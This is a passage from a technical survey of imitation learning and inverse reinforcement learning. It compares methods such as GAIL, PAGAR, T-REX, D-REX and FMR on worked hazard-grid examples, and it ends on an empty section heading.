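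TRAIL gives the discriminator two extra sets of observations, one from the demonstrator and one from the learner, that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. The first few frames of each episode work well because neither the demonstrator nor the learner has done anything useful yet. Whenever the discriminator classifies these frames correctly at least half the time, training pushes it to unlearn the features it used to tell them apart. On the grid, observations of the starting position would work, because the red and blue markers both begin there and only colour could separate them. TRAIL also ends the learner's episodes early, before successful behaviour becomes common in the learner's data. Robots trained with TRAIL matched the demonstrators on four manipulation tasks where ordinary GAIL failed, and did better than the demonstrators in the test with the changed gripper.

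Another remedy is to restrict how much information the discriminator receives. The variational discriminator bottleneck, used in a version of GAIL called VAIL, passes each observation through a noisy code that can carry only limited information. A simpler approach is to use a smaller discriminator or alter the images at random during training. Żołna and colleagues argue that such general restrictions can't stop the discriminator from using a feature that differs systematically. They can even make the problem worse when the irrelevant feature is easier to use. Marker colour takes one bit to record and a route takes more, so a tight bottleneck might keep the colour and discard the route.

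Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the problem arises because GAIL labels everything the learner does as a negative example, even after the learner has begun to succeed. They instead treat the learner's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, and assume that a fraction η of it is successful. A correction keeps the discriminator from separating the demonstrations from the learner's data more completely than that fraction would allow. This method outperformed a strong version of GAIL on two robotic tasks with camera images.

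It doesn't correct the demonstrator's lapses, though, because it counts every demonstration as a success. Under its objective, the best discriminator is D = ηd ÷ l, capped at 1. With η = 0.5 and the learner at 27%, D is again 0.5 on every visited tile. Reducing the influence of bad demonstrations requires more information, such as a confidence weight for each demonstration.

### Training against a set of rewards

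All of these methods train the learner on one reward at a time. Zhou and Li instead use the demonstrations to define a set of candidate rewards and look for a policy that does reasonably well under each. They call the method PAGAR, for Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward.

The candidate set contains every reward under which the demonstrator's return is within a chosen margin of the best possible, so the demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal under the right reward. Ideally, the set includes some task-aligned rewards, which score every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, even if nobody can identify them.

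Training then involves three parts. The protagonist is the policy that the experimenter will keep. The antagonist is a second policy that approximates the best return available under the current reward. A search looks for the candidate reward under which the protagonist falls furthest behind the antagonist. Writing U_r(π) for the return of policy π under reward r, the protagonist solves

minimise over π the maximum over r of [best possible U_r − U_r(π)].

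The bracket is the regret under r, so PAGAR minimises the worst-case regret over the set.

On the short-detour grid, suppose only the hazard penalty is unknown and the demonstrator takes the short route 27% of the time. With a margin of 1, the candidate penalties range from 0.21 to 1.90. A policy that crosses with probability p has a regret of 3.70p at the upper end and 1.37(1 − p) at the lower end. The larger regret is minimized when the two are equal, at p = 0.27, so PAGAR copies the demonstrator exactly in this example.

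With a margin of 3, the penalties would run from −0.70 to 4.37. If the experimenter excludes negative penalties, assuming that hazards can't be good, the regrets at the two ends become 11.1p and 2(1 − p). The best policy then crosses 15% of the time and does better than the demonstrator. The improvement comes from ruling out rewards that make hazards attractive while keeping those that make them very bad, so it depends on the experimenter's assumptions about the candidate rewards.

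Zhou and Li prove that the protagonist is acceptable if, roughly, the set contains a task-aligned reward, the aligned rewards clearly separate good policies from bad ones, and some policy has low regret across the whole set. They expect these conditions to be easier to meet in tasks with a yes-or-no outcome, such as reaching a goal while avoiding something.

The experiments tested PAGAR on two MiniGrid tasks, DoorKey, where the agent must use a key to open a door, and SimpleCrossing with one river. Object positions changed between episodes, and the agent could see only a small area in front of it. With ten demonstrations, adding PAGAR to GAIL or VAIL produced good policies after less training than GAIL or VAIL alone. With one demonstration, PAGAR combined with VAIL again needed much less training than VAIL alone.

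In the transfer test, all ten demonstrations came from SimpleCrossingS9N1, a 9-by-9 grid with one river. The learners then practised in grids with two or three rivers and in FourRooms, whose walls are arranged differently. PAGAR did better than GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn, another imitation method, in all three. This is evidence that the learners hadn't simply memorised a route.

But SimpleCrossing's rivers are walls, not lava, so the experiment doesn't test whether the learner recovered an aversion to hazards. Zhou and Li also scored the policies with each environment's own reward, which is zero unless the agent reaches the target. This score is a good measure of whether the agents did the task, but it doesn't show how closely any reward in the candidate set resembled the intended one. Running the same method on LavaCrossing and then comparing the best routes under the candidate rewards would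 come closer to showing this.

### Fewer possible rewards

PAGAR trains the policy on a wider set of rewards. A result in Li, Zhou and Zhang's *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) suggests that restricting the rewards a learner can represent also helps, if the restriction suits the task. Their learner estimates the movement rules from its own practice and uses the demonstrations only to choose a reward. They prove that the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rewards. For behavioural cloning, the number needed depends on the number of possible policies, which is usually far larger.

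Cloning keeps an advantage over adversarial learning when the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given state but the environment is unpredictable. A clone only has to match the demonstrator's actions, while an adversarial learner has to match the demonstrator's occupancy, which also depends on chance. Halving the error then takes about twice as many demonstrations for the clone and about four times as many for the adversarial learner.

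The grid experiment used a 9-by-9 board with a reward of 1 per step in the top-right corner, episodes of 20 steps, and a single demonstration with a total reward of 8. A move went in the intended direction 65% of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise. The learner was much simpler than the method in the proofs. It assigned a reward of 1 to any state-action pair in the demonstration and 0 to all others, then learned by trial and error. The researchers divided the board into square blocks and gave all cells in a block the same reward.

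The learner did about as well as a clone when each block was one cell, but it did significantly better with larger blocks and came close to the optimum. A second test kept the blocks at four cells by four and varied the chance that a move succeeded from 45% to 75%. Both learners improved as moves became more reliable, and the one with a reward table stayed ahead throughout.

Large blocks suited this board because it had no hazards for them to hide, and the learner only needed to know roughly where the reward was. The clone had no guidance outside the states in its single demonstration, so it acted at random in all other states. A block spread the reward to neighbouring cells, which drew the other learner back towards the corner.

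On the short-detour grid, dividing the cells into two-by-two blocks would put every hazard in the same block as the free tile above it. A reward with one value per block cannot penalise a hazard more than that tile, so the learner could not represent the intended reward, however many demonstrations it had. Grouping cells by type leaves only three values to learn, for free tiles, hazards and the goal, and still lets the learner represent the intended reward.

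## Learning methods that allow for the demonstrator's mistakes

GAIL takes short routes 27% of the time, as the demonstrator does, because its discriminator uses only how often each action occurs, not whether it was a mistake. Maximum-entropy IRL can do better, but only if the mistakes follow the noisy-choice model. Other methods use extra information, ranging from quality scores for a few demonstrations to a full list of the demonstrator's possible goals. In a grid test, the experimenter who supplies this information also knows the intended reward and can easily give part of it away.

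### Weighting the demonstrations

In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) use confidence scores, each of which is the probability that a recorded state-action pair came from an optimal policy rather than a worse one. They argue that scoring is easier than demonstrating, since a basketball fan can judge a move without being able to make it.

Their first method, 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning), needs confidence scores for only some of the pairs. A classifier trained on both the scored and unscored pairs predicts the missing scores. GAIL then trains as usual, except that each demonstrated pair is weighted by its confidence score divided by the mean score.

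Scoring whole routes is simplest on the short-detour grid. The table shows what the learner would copy from a demonstrator who takes the short route 27% of the time. With h = 1, the learner's regret equals the fraction of its routes that are short.

| Scorer | Confidence in safe route | Confidence in short route | Short routes after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats both alike | 1 | 1 | 27% |
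| Always right | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Mostly right | 0.9 | 0.2 | 8% |
| Overlooks hazards and likes speed | 0.5 | 1 | 43% |

In the third row, for example, the short routes have a total weight of 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.054 and the safe routes have 0.73 × 0.9 = 0.657. The short routes therefore make up 0.054 ÷ 0.711 = 8% of the total.

The second method, IC-GAIL, does not use a separate classifier. It mixes the learner's behaviour with the behaviour that scorers marked as bad and trains the learner until the mixture matches the original demonstrations. With perfect scores, 27% of the mixture is this bad behaviour, all of it short routes. If the learner crosses with probability p, the mixture crosses with probability 0.27 + 0.73p, which matches the demonstrator's 0.27 only when p = 0.

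Wu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots. A third of the demonstrations came from an optimal policy and the rest from two partly trained ones, and a fifth of the pairs had scores. Both methods did much better than GAIL on the same demonstrations, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy in four tasks, though it learned more slowly than 2IWIL. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm. This is expected because random errors average out over many demonstrations. The experiment didn't test systematic errors, such as those of a scorer who always overlooks hazards.

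The scores also need a source. Wu and colleagues simulated human scorers with a trained classifier. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had no scores for its comparison, so it used each demonstrator's normalised reward. In a grid test, using that reward would give the learner information about h. It would also give every route from one demonstrator the same score, so a learner with a single demonstrator would still copy the 27%.

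### Weights without scores

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, calculate the weights from GAIL's own discriminator and policy. If D near 1 still means "demonstrator", the weight of an action is

w = [π × D ÷ (1 − D)]^(1/(b + 1)),

where π is the learner's probability of taking the action and b is a positive tuning constant. For the best discriminator, D ÷ (1 − D) equals w × p ÷ π, where p is the demonstrator's probability of taking the action. The learner's π cancels, and the weight settles at w = p^(1/b). The method therefore gives more weight to common actions, on the assumption that demonstrators take better actions more often.

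With b = 1, the weight is p itself. At the start of the short-detour grid, going up counts for 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 and going right for 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.07, so the learner's target for going right falls from 27% to 12%. But if the demonstrators go right 73% of the time because most of them don't see the hazards, the same calculation raises that target to 88%.

Wang and colleagues expect good demonstrations to resemble one another and mistakes to "differ from one another". Random slips fit this description, but mistakes from a shared bias don't, because a biased demonstrator crosses the same three hazards every time.

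When half the demonstrations came from an optimal policy, a simulated four-legged robot travelled 182.0 units with the weighted learner and 113.6 with GAIL. Both methods failed when an eighth or fewer of the demonstrations were optimal.

The learner does not need a majority of good demonstrations if the demonstrators differ in skill and the recordings show who gave each demonstration. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair. They assume that all demonstrators mix the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour, in different proportions. The classifier's predictions help separate the two behaviours and estimate each demonstrator's skill.

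Suppose demonstrator A takes the short route 10% of the time and demonstrator B takes it 44% of the time, so a short route is about four times as likely to come from B. This pattern would appear if A is skilled and the short route is bad, but also if B is skilled and the short route is good. Pan and colleagues therefore need at least one answer from an expert to determine which behaviour is good. Armstrong and Mindermann make the more general point that observation alone can't distinguish a reward from its reverse. If the short route is bad and the expert answers wrongly, the learner copies it. If A and B both took the short route 27% of the time, the average would be the same, but the classifier couldn't tell them apart.

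In one experiment, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's behaviour was optimal. Pan and colleagues report that their method still performed about as well as methods trained only on the optimal part.

### Ranking the demonstrations

Weighting can only make recorded routes rarer or more common, so it can't produce a new one. A learner that instead fits a reward to a ranking of those routes can use the reward to plan a route better than any of them.

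T-REX, or Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, does this with a neural network. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, train the network to predict which of two routes ranks higher:

P(A ranks above B) = exp(reward of A) ÷ (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)),

where the reward of a route is the sum of the learned rewards along it. The network usually trains on short segments instead of whole routes, so a few demonstrations provide thousands of comparisons. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the learned reward.

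Suppose someone ranks the safe route above the short one on the short-detour grid. If the rewards for moves and the goal are fixed, then 4 > 6 − 3h, so h is above 2/3. An optimal demonstrator who took the safe route would give the same bound. The training loss for this pair, ln(1 + exp(2 − 3h)), is 0.31 at h = 1 and 0.0009 at h = 3, and it keeps falling as h rises. The learned value of h therefore depends on the upper limit the experimenter sets for it.

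Rankings are more informative when they include routes that no good demonstrator would take. For example, a ranking could include a safe route that wastes two moves and returns 2. With h = 1, the short route returns 3 and ranks above it, so 6 − 3h > 2 and h is below 4/3. With an optimal demonstrator, getting this upper bound required the long-detour grid. Rankings can also show how bad a severe hazard is. With h = 100, the short route ties with a safe route that wastes 298 moves, so the useful comparisons would be with routes of about that length.

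Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove a general version of this advantage. In some environments, a learned reward can make the expert's policy optimal but give the same return to a poor policy and a far worse one. Ranking the two policies rules that reward out. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison removes the weights on one side of a plane. They calculate that k = log₂(1 ÷ (1 − x/100)) random comparisons are enough to remove x% of the possible weights, so seven are enough for 99%. But real comparisons aren't random, and ranking the same two routes seven times would remove no more weights than ranking them once.

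Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game ranked by their true scores. It beat the best demonstration in seven games. It scored 221.3 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Paid workers who watched pairs of Atari videos ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games.

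A ranking can lead the learner to the wrong reward, as it did in Pong, where the learned reward favoured longer games in which neither side won by much. The learner could make the same mistake on the short-detour grid if it has to infer the reward for a move as well as h. The safe route is longer than the short one, so a reward of 1 per move and 0 for hazards would rank the two correctly. Adding the safe route with two wasted moves to the ranking rules out this reward, because that route is the longest of the three but ranks last.

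### Rankings made by adding noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) makes its own rankings. Brown and colleagues clone the demonstrator, run the clone with increasing amounts of random noise, and rank routes produced with less noise above those produced with more. T-REX then learns a reward from this ranking. The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes the clone worse.

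On the short-detour grid, suppose noise means choosing between the two routes by coin toss in 40% of episodes. This noise raises a clone's crossing rate from 27% to 36% and lowers its average return with h = 1 from 3.73 to 3.64, so ranking the clone without noise above the noisy one is correct. If the rewards for moves and the goal are fixed, the learner infers from this ranking that h is above 2/3, always takes the safe route and outperforms its demonstrator.

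If the demonstrator always crosses, the same noise makes the clone take the safe route in 20% of episodes and raises its return from 3 to 3.2. D-REX still ranks the noisier routes lower and infers that h is below 2/3. This demonstrator does worse than a coin toss between the routes, which breaks the method's assumption.

Adding noise to single moves usually makes the clone worse, because random moves waste time. But D-REX doesn't use the intended reward to rank routes. A demonstrator who always crosses produces the same clone, noisy routes and ranking whether h is 0 or 100, so the ranking can't show how severe the hazard is.

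Brown and colleagues also show that the learner is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator's regret exceeds the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the learner's occupancy is from optimal. The second is 2e ÷ (1 − γ), where e is the largest error in the learned reward and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 makes the second term 2. The guarantee is therefore most useful with poor demonstrators, who leave more room for improvement.

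In *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, Huo, Wang and Xu point out that D-REX ignores how far apart two noise levels are, so it treats a clone with 5% noise and one with 80% noise as equally inferior to the original. They use the difference in noise to weight each comparison, and report better results than D-REX on Atari games and simulated robots.

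Both ranking methods can do badly with little data. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the four-legged robot travelled 63.4 units when trained with D-REX and 9.3 with T-REX, compared with 113.6 with GAIL. T-REX learned from only a coarse ranking of two demonstrators, and D-REX had to start from a policy cloned from imperfect demonstrations.

### Limits on each demonstrator's regret

A ranking gives the order of two demonstrators but not the distance between them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses a number instead: an upper limit, ε, on each demonstrator's regret. A reward r stays in the feasible set if, for every demonstrator k,

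best possible return under r − return of demonstrator k under r ≤ ε for demonstrator k.

PAGAR's candidate set works the same way, but here each demonstrator can have a different limit. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set.

For example, a careful demonstrator on the short-detour grid has a regret limit of 0.5 and always takes the safe route. That route's regret is 2 − 3h when h is below 2/3, so h must be at least 0.5. A careless demonstrator has a limit of 1.2 and always takes the short route. That route's regret is 3h − 2 when h is above 2/3, so h can be at most 1.07. Only the careless demonstrator's choice can give an upper bound on h.

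This works only if the limits are correct. If the true penalty h is 100, the careless demonstrator's regret is 298. A limit of 1.2 excludes the true penalty, and a learner that plans with h = 1.07 crosses the hazards on the long-detour grid and incurs a regret of 296. A limit of 300 would be correct but would allow any h up to 100.67. To set a tight, correct limit for this demonstrator, the experimenter almost has to know h already. When the limits are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while checking performance on validation data.

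The feasible set also contains useless rewards, such as one that gives the same amount everywhere. The method therefore picks the feasible reward under which the average demonstrator outperforms a poor baseline, such as a random policy, by the largest margin.

The main experiment used the 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and its results are averaged over 20 random maps. The learner received 100 episodes of 40 steps from each demonstrator, with the same limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator. The table gives the regret of behaviour that is truly optimal under the learned reward. A regret of 0 is ideal.

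| What the demonstrators know | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the harder case, each demonstrator uses a different portal. Maximum-entropy IRL bases the reward on what most demonstrators do, and most ignore any given portal. The feasible-set method requires the reward to satisfy every demonstrator's limit, so the majority can't override the one demonstrator who uses that portal.

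However, a low score shows only that the right behaviour loses little under the learned reward. A reward that is the same everywhere would score a perfect 0, since no behaviour loses anything under it, although the rule for picking a reward excludes that case. To test whether the learned reward leads to the right behaviour, one could plan with it and measure regret under the intended reward.

The paper also applies the method to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that require five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above one with at most one error in 70% of comparisons, against 32% for the maximum-entropy baseline. Giving every answer the same score would give 50%.

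### Feedback on single moves

An observer can also mark the moves that went wrong. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, 2026) adds such feedback to existing imitation methods. For each recorded move with negative feedback, its method, FMR, adds a penalty to the training loss of ln 10 (about 2.3) times the learner's probability of making that move. For a move with positive feedback, it penalises all the alternatives instead.

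Take a clone of the demonstrator who crosses 27% of the time, and let p be its probability of going right at the start. If every recorded move to the right gets negative feedback, training minimises

−0.73 ln(1 − p) − 0.27 ln p + 0.27 × 2.3 × p.

The minimum is at p = 0.18, so the clone crosses 18% of the time. Adding positive feedback for every move up reduces this to 9%. Stronger feedback would reduce it further.

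Now suppose every demonstration crosses and every first move gets negative feedback. The clone goes right 43% of the time, but its data don't determine how to divide the other 57% among up, down and left, because the feedback only marks the first move as a mistake and doesn't show what to do instead.

Poole and Lee tested FMR in a three-dimensional navigation task with floor hazards and blocking walls. People recorded 50 demonstrations of each of two intended paths. They also recorded 50 imperfect demonstrations that circled the goal without reaching it. A human observer watched replays of the imperfect demonstrations and gave feedback, which the program applied to the preceding 600 milliseconds.

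Adding FMR to ReCOIL, the strongest of the four imitation methods tested, reduced the share of steps that violated a hazard by up to 92% on a diagonal path and 67% on a path along the boundary. The imperfect demonstrations often crossed the diagonal path but rarely followed the boundary, so they contained less useful material for the second task. Removing the positive feedback made almost no difference. When only a fifth of the imperfect demonstrations had feedback, ReCOIL with FMR was barely better than ReCOIL alone.

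The agent couldn't observe the hazards, so it couldn't have learned that they are bad. It learned to follow a path that avoids them. FMR also produces a policy rather than a reward, so the agent keeps to its old route when the hazards move, as any cloned policy would.

### Choosing from a list of goals

If the experimenter can list every goal the demonstrator might have, the learner only has to choose among them. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) starts with demonstrations sorted by goal and trains a separate imitation policy for each goal, using behavioral cloning, GAIL or AIRL. It then compares the actions in a new, partly observed route with those each policy would take, and picks the goal whose policy fits best.

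This approach uses a demonstrator's habits. Suppose a demonstrator takes the short route 27% of the time when asked to avoid hazards and every time when asked only to reach the goal. A first move up then identifies the request to avoid hazards, while a first move to the right is about four times as likely if the request was only to reach the goal. The learner doesn't need a theory of why the demonstrator lapses, because it can learn from the sorted examples how often lapses occur under each goal.

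Elhadad and colleagues tested this on a 9-by-9 MiniGrid board with one obstacle and no hazard tiles. They compared it with GRAQL, which learns a near-optimal policy for each goal from rewards. The scores are F1, a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect.

In the test of biased behaviour, the demonstrator always took a shortest path but favoured a particular one for each of two goals. With 20% to 40% of a route visible, all three versions of GRAIL scored 1, while GRAQL scored about 0.3 to 0.5. In the test of suboptimal behaviour, the demonstrator made needless turns before each action. With six possible goals and 30% of the route visible, the cloning version of GRAIL scored 0.84 and GRAQL scored 0.57.

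With optimal demonstrators in the same six-goal setting, GRAQL scored 0.87, the cloning version 0.79 and the GAIL version 0.92. Learning a demonstrator's habits from seven examples per goal is therefore most useful when the demonstrator consistently departs from optimal behavior.

The program always outputs the name of one goal from its list, not a reward. If the list contains "reach the goal" and "reach the goal and avoid hazards", it cannot represent a demonstrator who will accept one hazard to save three moves. Sorting the demonstrations also requires the experimenter to know the goal behind every training example, which is what IRL tries to infer.

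### The methods compared

| Method | Extra input | Main assumption | Typical failure on a hazard grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2IWIL and IC-GAIL | Confidence scores for some moves | Scores are right on average | A scorer who overlooks hazards makes crossings more common |
| Learned weights (Wang and colleagues) | None | Good behaviour is common and mistakes are scattered | Strengthens a majority's habit of crossing |
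| Inferred skill (Pan and colleagues) | Demonstrators' identities and at least one expert answer | Demonstrators differ in skill but share the same good and bad behaviour | One wrong answer swaps good and bad |
| T-REX | A ranking of routes | The ranking mostly follows the intended reward | Rewards something that goes with a high rank, such as length |
| D-REX | None | Noise makes the clone worse | Produces the same ranking for mild and catastrophic hazards |
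| Feasible reward set | A limit on each demonstrator's regret | Every limit is correct | A tight limit can exclude the true penalty, and a loose one leaves it open |
| FMR | Good or bad marks on single moves | The recordings contain some of the right behaviour | Keeps to the old route when hazards move |
| GRAIL | A full list of goals and demonstrations sorted by goal | The true goal is on the list | Picks a listed goal even when none is right |

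## Ruling out coding errors and episode-length effects

A learner that walks into a hazard may have inferred the wrong goal, or its code may contain a reversed formula. The original GAIL paper uses D = 1 for the learner and D = 0 for the demonstrator, so its reward is −log D. The open-source library `imitation` swaps the labels, so its reward is −log(1 − D). A programmer who combined the paper's reward with the library's labels would give the learner 2.30 for a hazard tile with D = 0.1 and only 0.69 for a free tile with D = 0.5. The learner would then seek out whatever the demonstrator avoids, which an experimenter could easily mistake for a reversed goal.

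False passes also happen, and they are harder to notice because people rarely check a successful result for bugs. Both kinds of error can come from termination bias, in which a learner ends or prolongs its episodes because its rewards all have the same sign.

### Rewards with only one sign

Suppose the hazards on the short-detour grid end the episode and the learner's reward is log D. Since D is below 1, every step has a negative reward. If D is 0.5 on each step of the safe route, the six moves total 6 × ln 0.5 = −4.16. Entering the first hazard at once, with D = 0.1, ends the episode with a total of −2.30. The learner therefore gets more reward by entering the hazard, even though the discriminator correctly rates it as much less typical of the demonstrator. For the safe route to score higher, D on the hazard would have to be below 0.5⁶, or 1/64.

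If the demonstrator never enters a hazard, a perfect discriminator outputs D = 0 there, and log D is infinitely bad. But real discriminators rarely output exactly 0, and faulty demonstrators do enter hazards. Suppose the demonstrator dies in 10% of episodes and the learner in a fraction p of them, always by going right at the start. If all other episodes follow the safe route, the best discriminator makes the two choices score the same when

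6 × ln(0.9 ÷ (1.9 − p)) = ln(0.1 ÷ (0.1 + p)),

which gives p = 0.64. The learner settles on dying more than six times as often as its demonstrator. With the log-odds reward it would settle at 10%.

GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), has the opposite effect, since no step can score below zero. Suppose D is 0.1 for moves to the left along the top row, which the demonstrator never makes. Stepping left and back again adds 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80. With a limit of 100 moves, a learner that does this 47 times before finishing collects 41.7, compared with 4.16 for going directly to the goal. The discriminator will lower D for the repeated moves, but this only shrinks the reward for the extra steps and cannot make it negative.

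*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that even the best discriminator may not stop the loitering. In the paper's example, the demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps for both, so D = 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The reward for the backward move is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learner's route returns 2.44 and the direct route returns 1.78. The direct route would return more only with a discount factor below about 0.73, far lower than the usual values.

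On a hazard grid, either bias can be mistaken for a goal. A learner that loiters avoids hazards that end the episode, because entering one would stop its rewards. An experimenter who counts only hazard entries will record this as a success. If hazards don't end the episode, log D favours the route with fewer moves. On the long-detour grid with h = 1, that short route is also the correct one.

Published experiments suggest this effect can be large. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced GAIL's discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so the reward was the same positive number at every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes last longer if it stays up, the agent used no demonstrations but reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same reward formula failed completely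 with 600 human demonstrations.

The log-odds reward can be positive or negative, but it can still favour short episodes. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner's behaviour, so most steps score below zero. If D is 0.2 on each move of the safe route and 0.05 on the hazard, the totals are −8.32 and −2.94, so dying at once again scores higher. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners with this reward commonly finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

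### Scoring the end of the episode

Software usually treats a finished episode as if the agent had entered an absorbing state, where it stays for ever and collects a reward of 0. Zero is better than any value of log D and worse than any positive value of −log(1 − D), so the choice of zero creates the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator score the absorbing state instead. Their program adds this state to the end of each demonstration and each learner episode that reached a true ending, and marks it with an extra input set to 1 while all other inputs are 0. The return from the final move becomes

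r(final move) + γ × r(absorbing state) ÷ (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. Computing this sum directly proved much less stable than letting the reinforcement learning algorithm learn its value step by step.

Suppose the short-detour grid has a limit of 20 steps, no discounting, and D = 0.5 in the absorbing state. Under log D, the safe route takes six moves and 14 absorbing steps, which total −13.86. Dying at once takes one move at −2.30 and 19 absorbing steps, which total −15.47. The safe route scores 1.61 higher, entirely because of how much the hazard differs from the demonstrator's behaviour. Loitering no longer raises the total under −log(1 − D) either, because a move to the left gives 0.11 and replaces a step that would give 0.69.

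*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues) tested the absorbing-state correction in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In five of its ten tasks, episode length varied and longer episodes went with better behaviour. On those five, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas when there was no absorbing state. Adding the absorbing state removed that advantage, which suggests that much of the formula's earlier success came from the sign of the reward.

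A weakness remains on grids where both the goal and the hazards end the episode, because the absorbing state looks the same after either ending. A demonstrator who reaches the goal in six moves spends 14 of the 20 steps in that state. While the learner still rarely finishes, D is high there, say 0.9. If D is 0.5 on the safe moves and 0.1 on the hazard, the log-odds reward gives 39.6 for dying at once and 30.8 for the safe route. The incentive to die fades once the learner spends more time in the absorbing state than the demonstrator does, but it can spoil a short training run. Marking the two endings differently avoids the problem.

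The alternative is to give every episode the same length. An agent that reaches the goal stays there until step 20, and one that enters a fatal hazard stays trapped on it. With D = 0.1 on the hazard at every step, being trapped scores −46.1 under log D, while the safe route scores −13.9. Steps after arrival or death must give a reward of 0 to keep the intended returns unchanged. The step limit must also be long enough for every route being compared, which means at least eight moves on the long-detour grid.

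imitation's documentation argues for fixed lengths because the rule for ending an episode gives away information about the reward. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and the episode ends when the pole falls, any constant positive reward is enough to learn the task. The learner has to get only one bit right, the sign. Scoring the absorbing state doesn't remove this information, but lets every algorithm exploit it equally. Fixed lengths also make the constant that AIRL can't determine harmless.

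Fixed-length episodes usually slow training because they include steps where nothing is left to decide. In 2025, Chirra and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps for their simulated robots but kept variable lengths for a set of small arcade games, where fixed lengths significantly reduced performance. Fixed lengths are the better default for a small hazard grid, which trains so quickly that the extra steps hardly matter.

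### DERAIL's diagnostic tasks

An experimenter can detect many such faults before running the hazard test by trying the learner on tasks with known answers. DERAIL, a suite of such tasks by Freire and colleagues, follows three design rules. Isolation means each task tests one thing, so a failure points to a cause. Parsimony means each task is as simple as possible, so it runs fast enough to repeat many times. Coverage means the suite as a whole tests a broad range of abilities and common flaws.

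The researchers trained each algorithm for 500,000 steps on each task, with 15 seeds, and left most settings at their defaults. The imitation learners received demonstrations from an optimal expert, with as many demonstration steps as training steps. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the expert. In tasks with few states, the researchers computed the expected return exactly. In the others, they averaged returns over 1,000 episodes.

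EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− test for termination bias. In both tasks, the agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is 1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep alternating in EarlyTerm+ and end the episode in EarlyTerm−. The GAIL implementations from the imitation and Stable Baselines libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. Justin Fu's implementation did the reverse. A researcher who tried only one implementation on one task could therefore have concluded either that GAIL matches the expert or that it does worse than random.

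RiskyPath tests whether a learner accounts for chance. From the start, the agent can take a safe path through one intermediate state to a goal worth 1 per step, or a risky action that leads straight to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100 per step. If an episode covers five states, including the start, the safe path returns 3, while the risky action returns 4 or −400, averaging −198. The original maximum-entropy IRL assumes the demonstrator can choose any route, including the lucky one straight to the goal, and it scored poorly here. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version that accounts for chance, did well. On a hazard grid where moves sometimes go astray, an agent using the original method could walk too close to the hazards even with the correct penalty.

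In the paper's appendix, the risky action can lead to the intermediate state instead of the bad state described in the main text. The −100 could then never occur, and the risky action would be the best choice, with an average of 3.5. Maximum-entropy IRL's low score makes sense only under the main text's version. Anyone reusing the task should print the transition table in the installed code to check which version it uses before interpreting a score.

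In NoisyObs, the agent must reach the centre of a five-by-five grid and stay there. Its input is its two coordinates followed by 20 random numbers, which it has to learn to ignore. Behavioural cloning was nearly optimal. The Stable Baselines implementation of GAIL did much worse than the other two implementations, so poor results with irrelevant inputs may come from the implementation rather than the method.

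In InitShift, the tree with two choices, the expert always goes right, but on the learner's branch the left leaf gives 1 and the right leaf −1. Algorithms whose learned reward could depend on the action learned to reward going right, so they did worse than random, which missing information alone would not explain. Those with state-only rewards scored closer to random. The one algorithm that succeeded learned from comparisons between pairs of its own routes, which covered the branch the expert never visited. A near-random score on this task is therefore not a sign of a bug in a learner that has only the demonstrations.

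### The same software today

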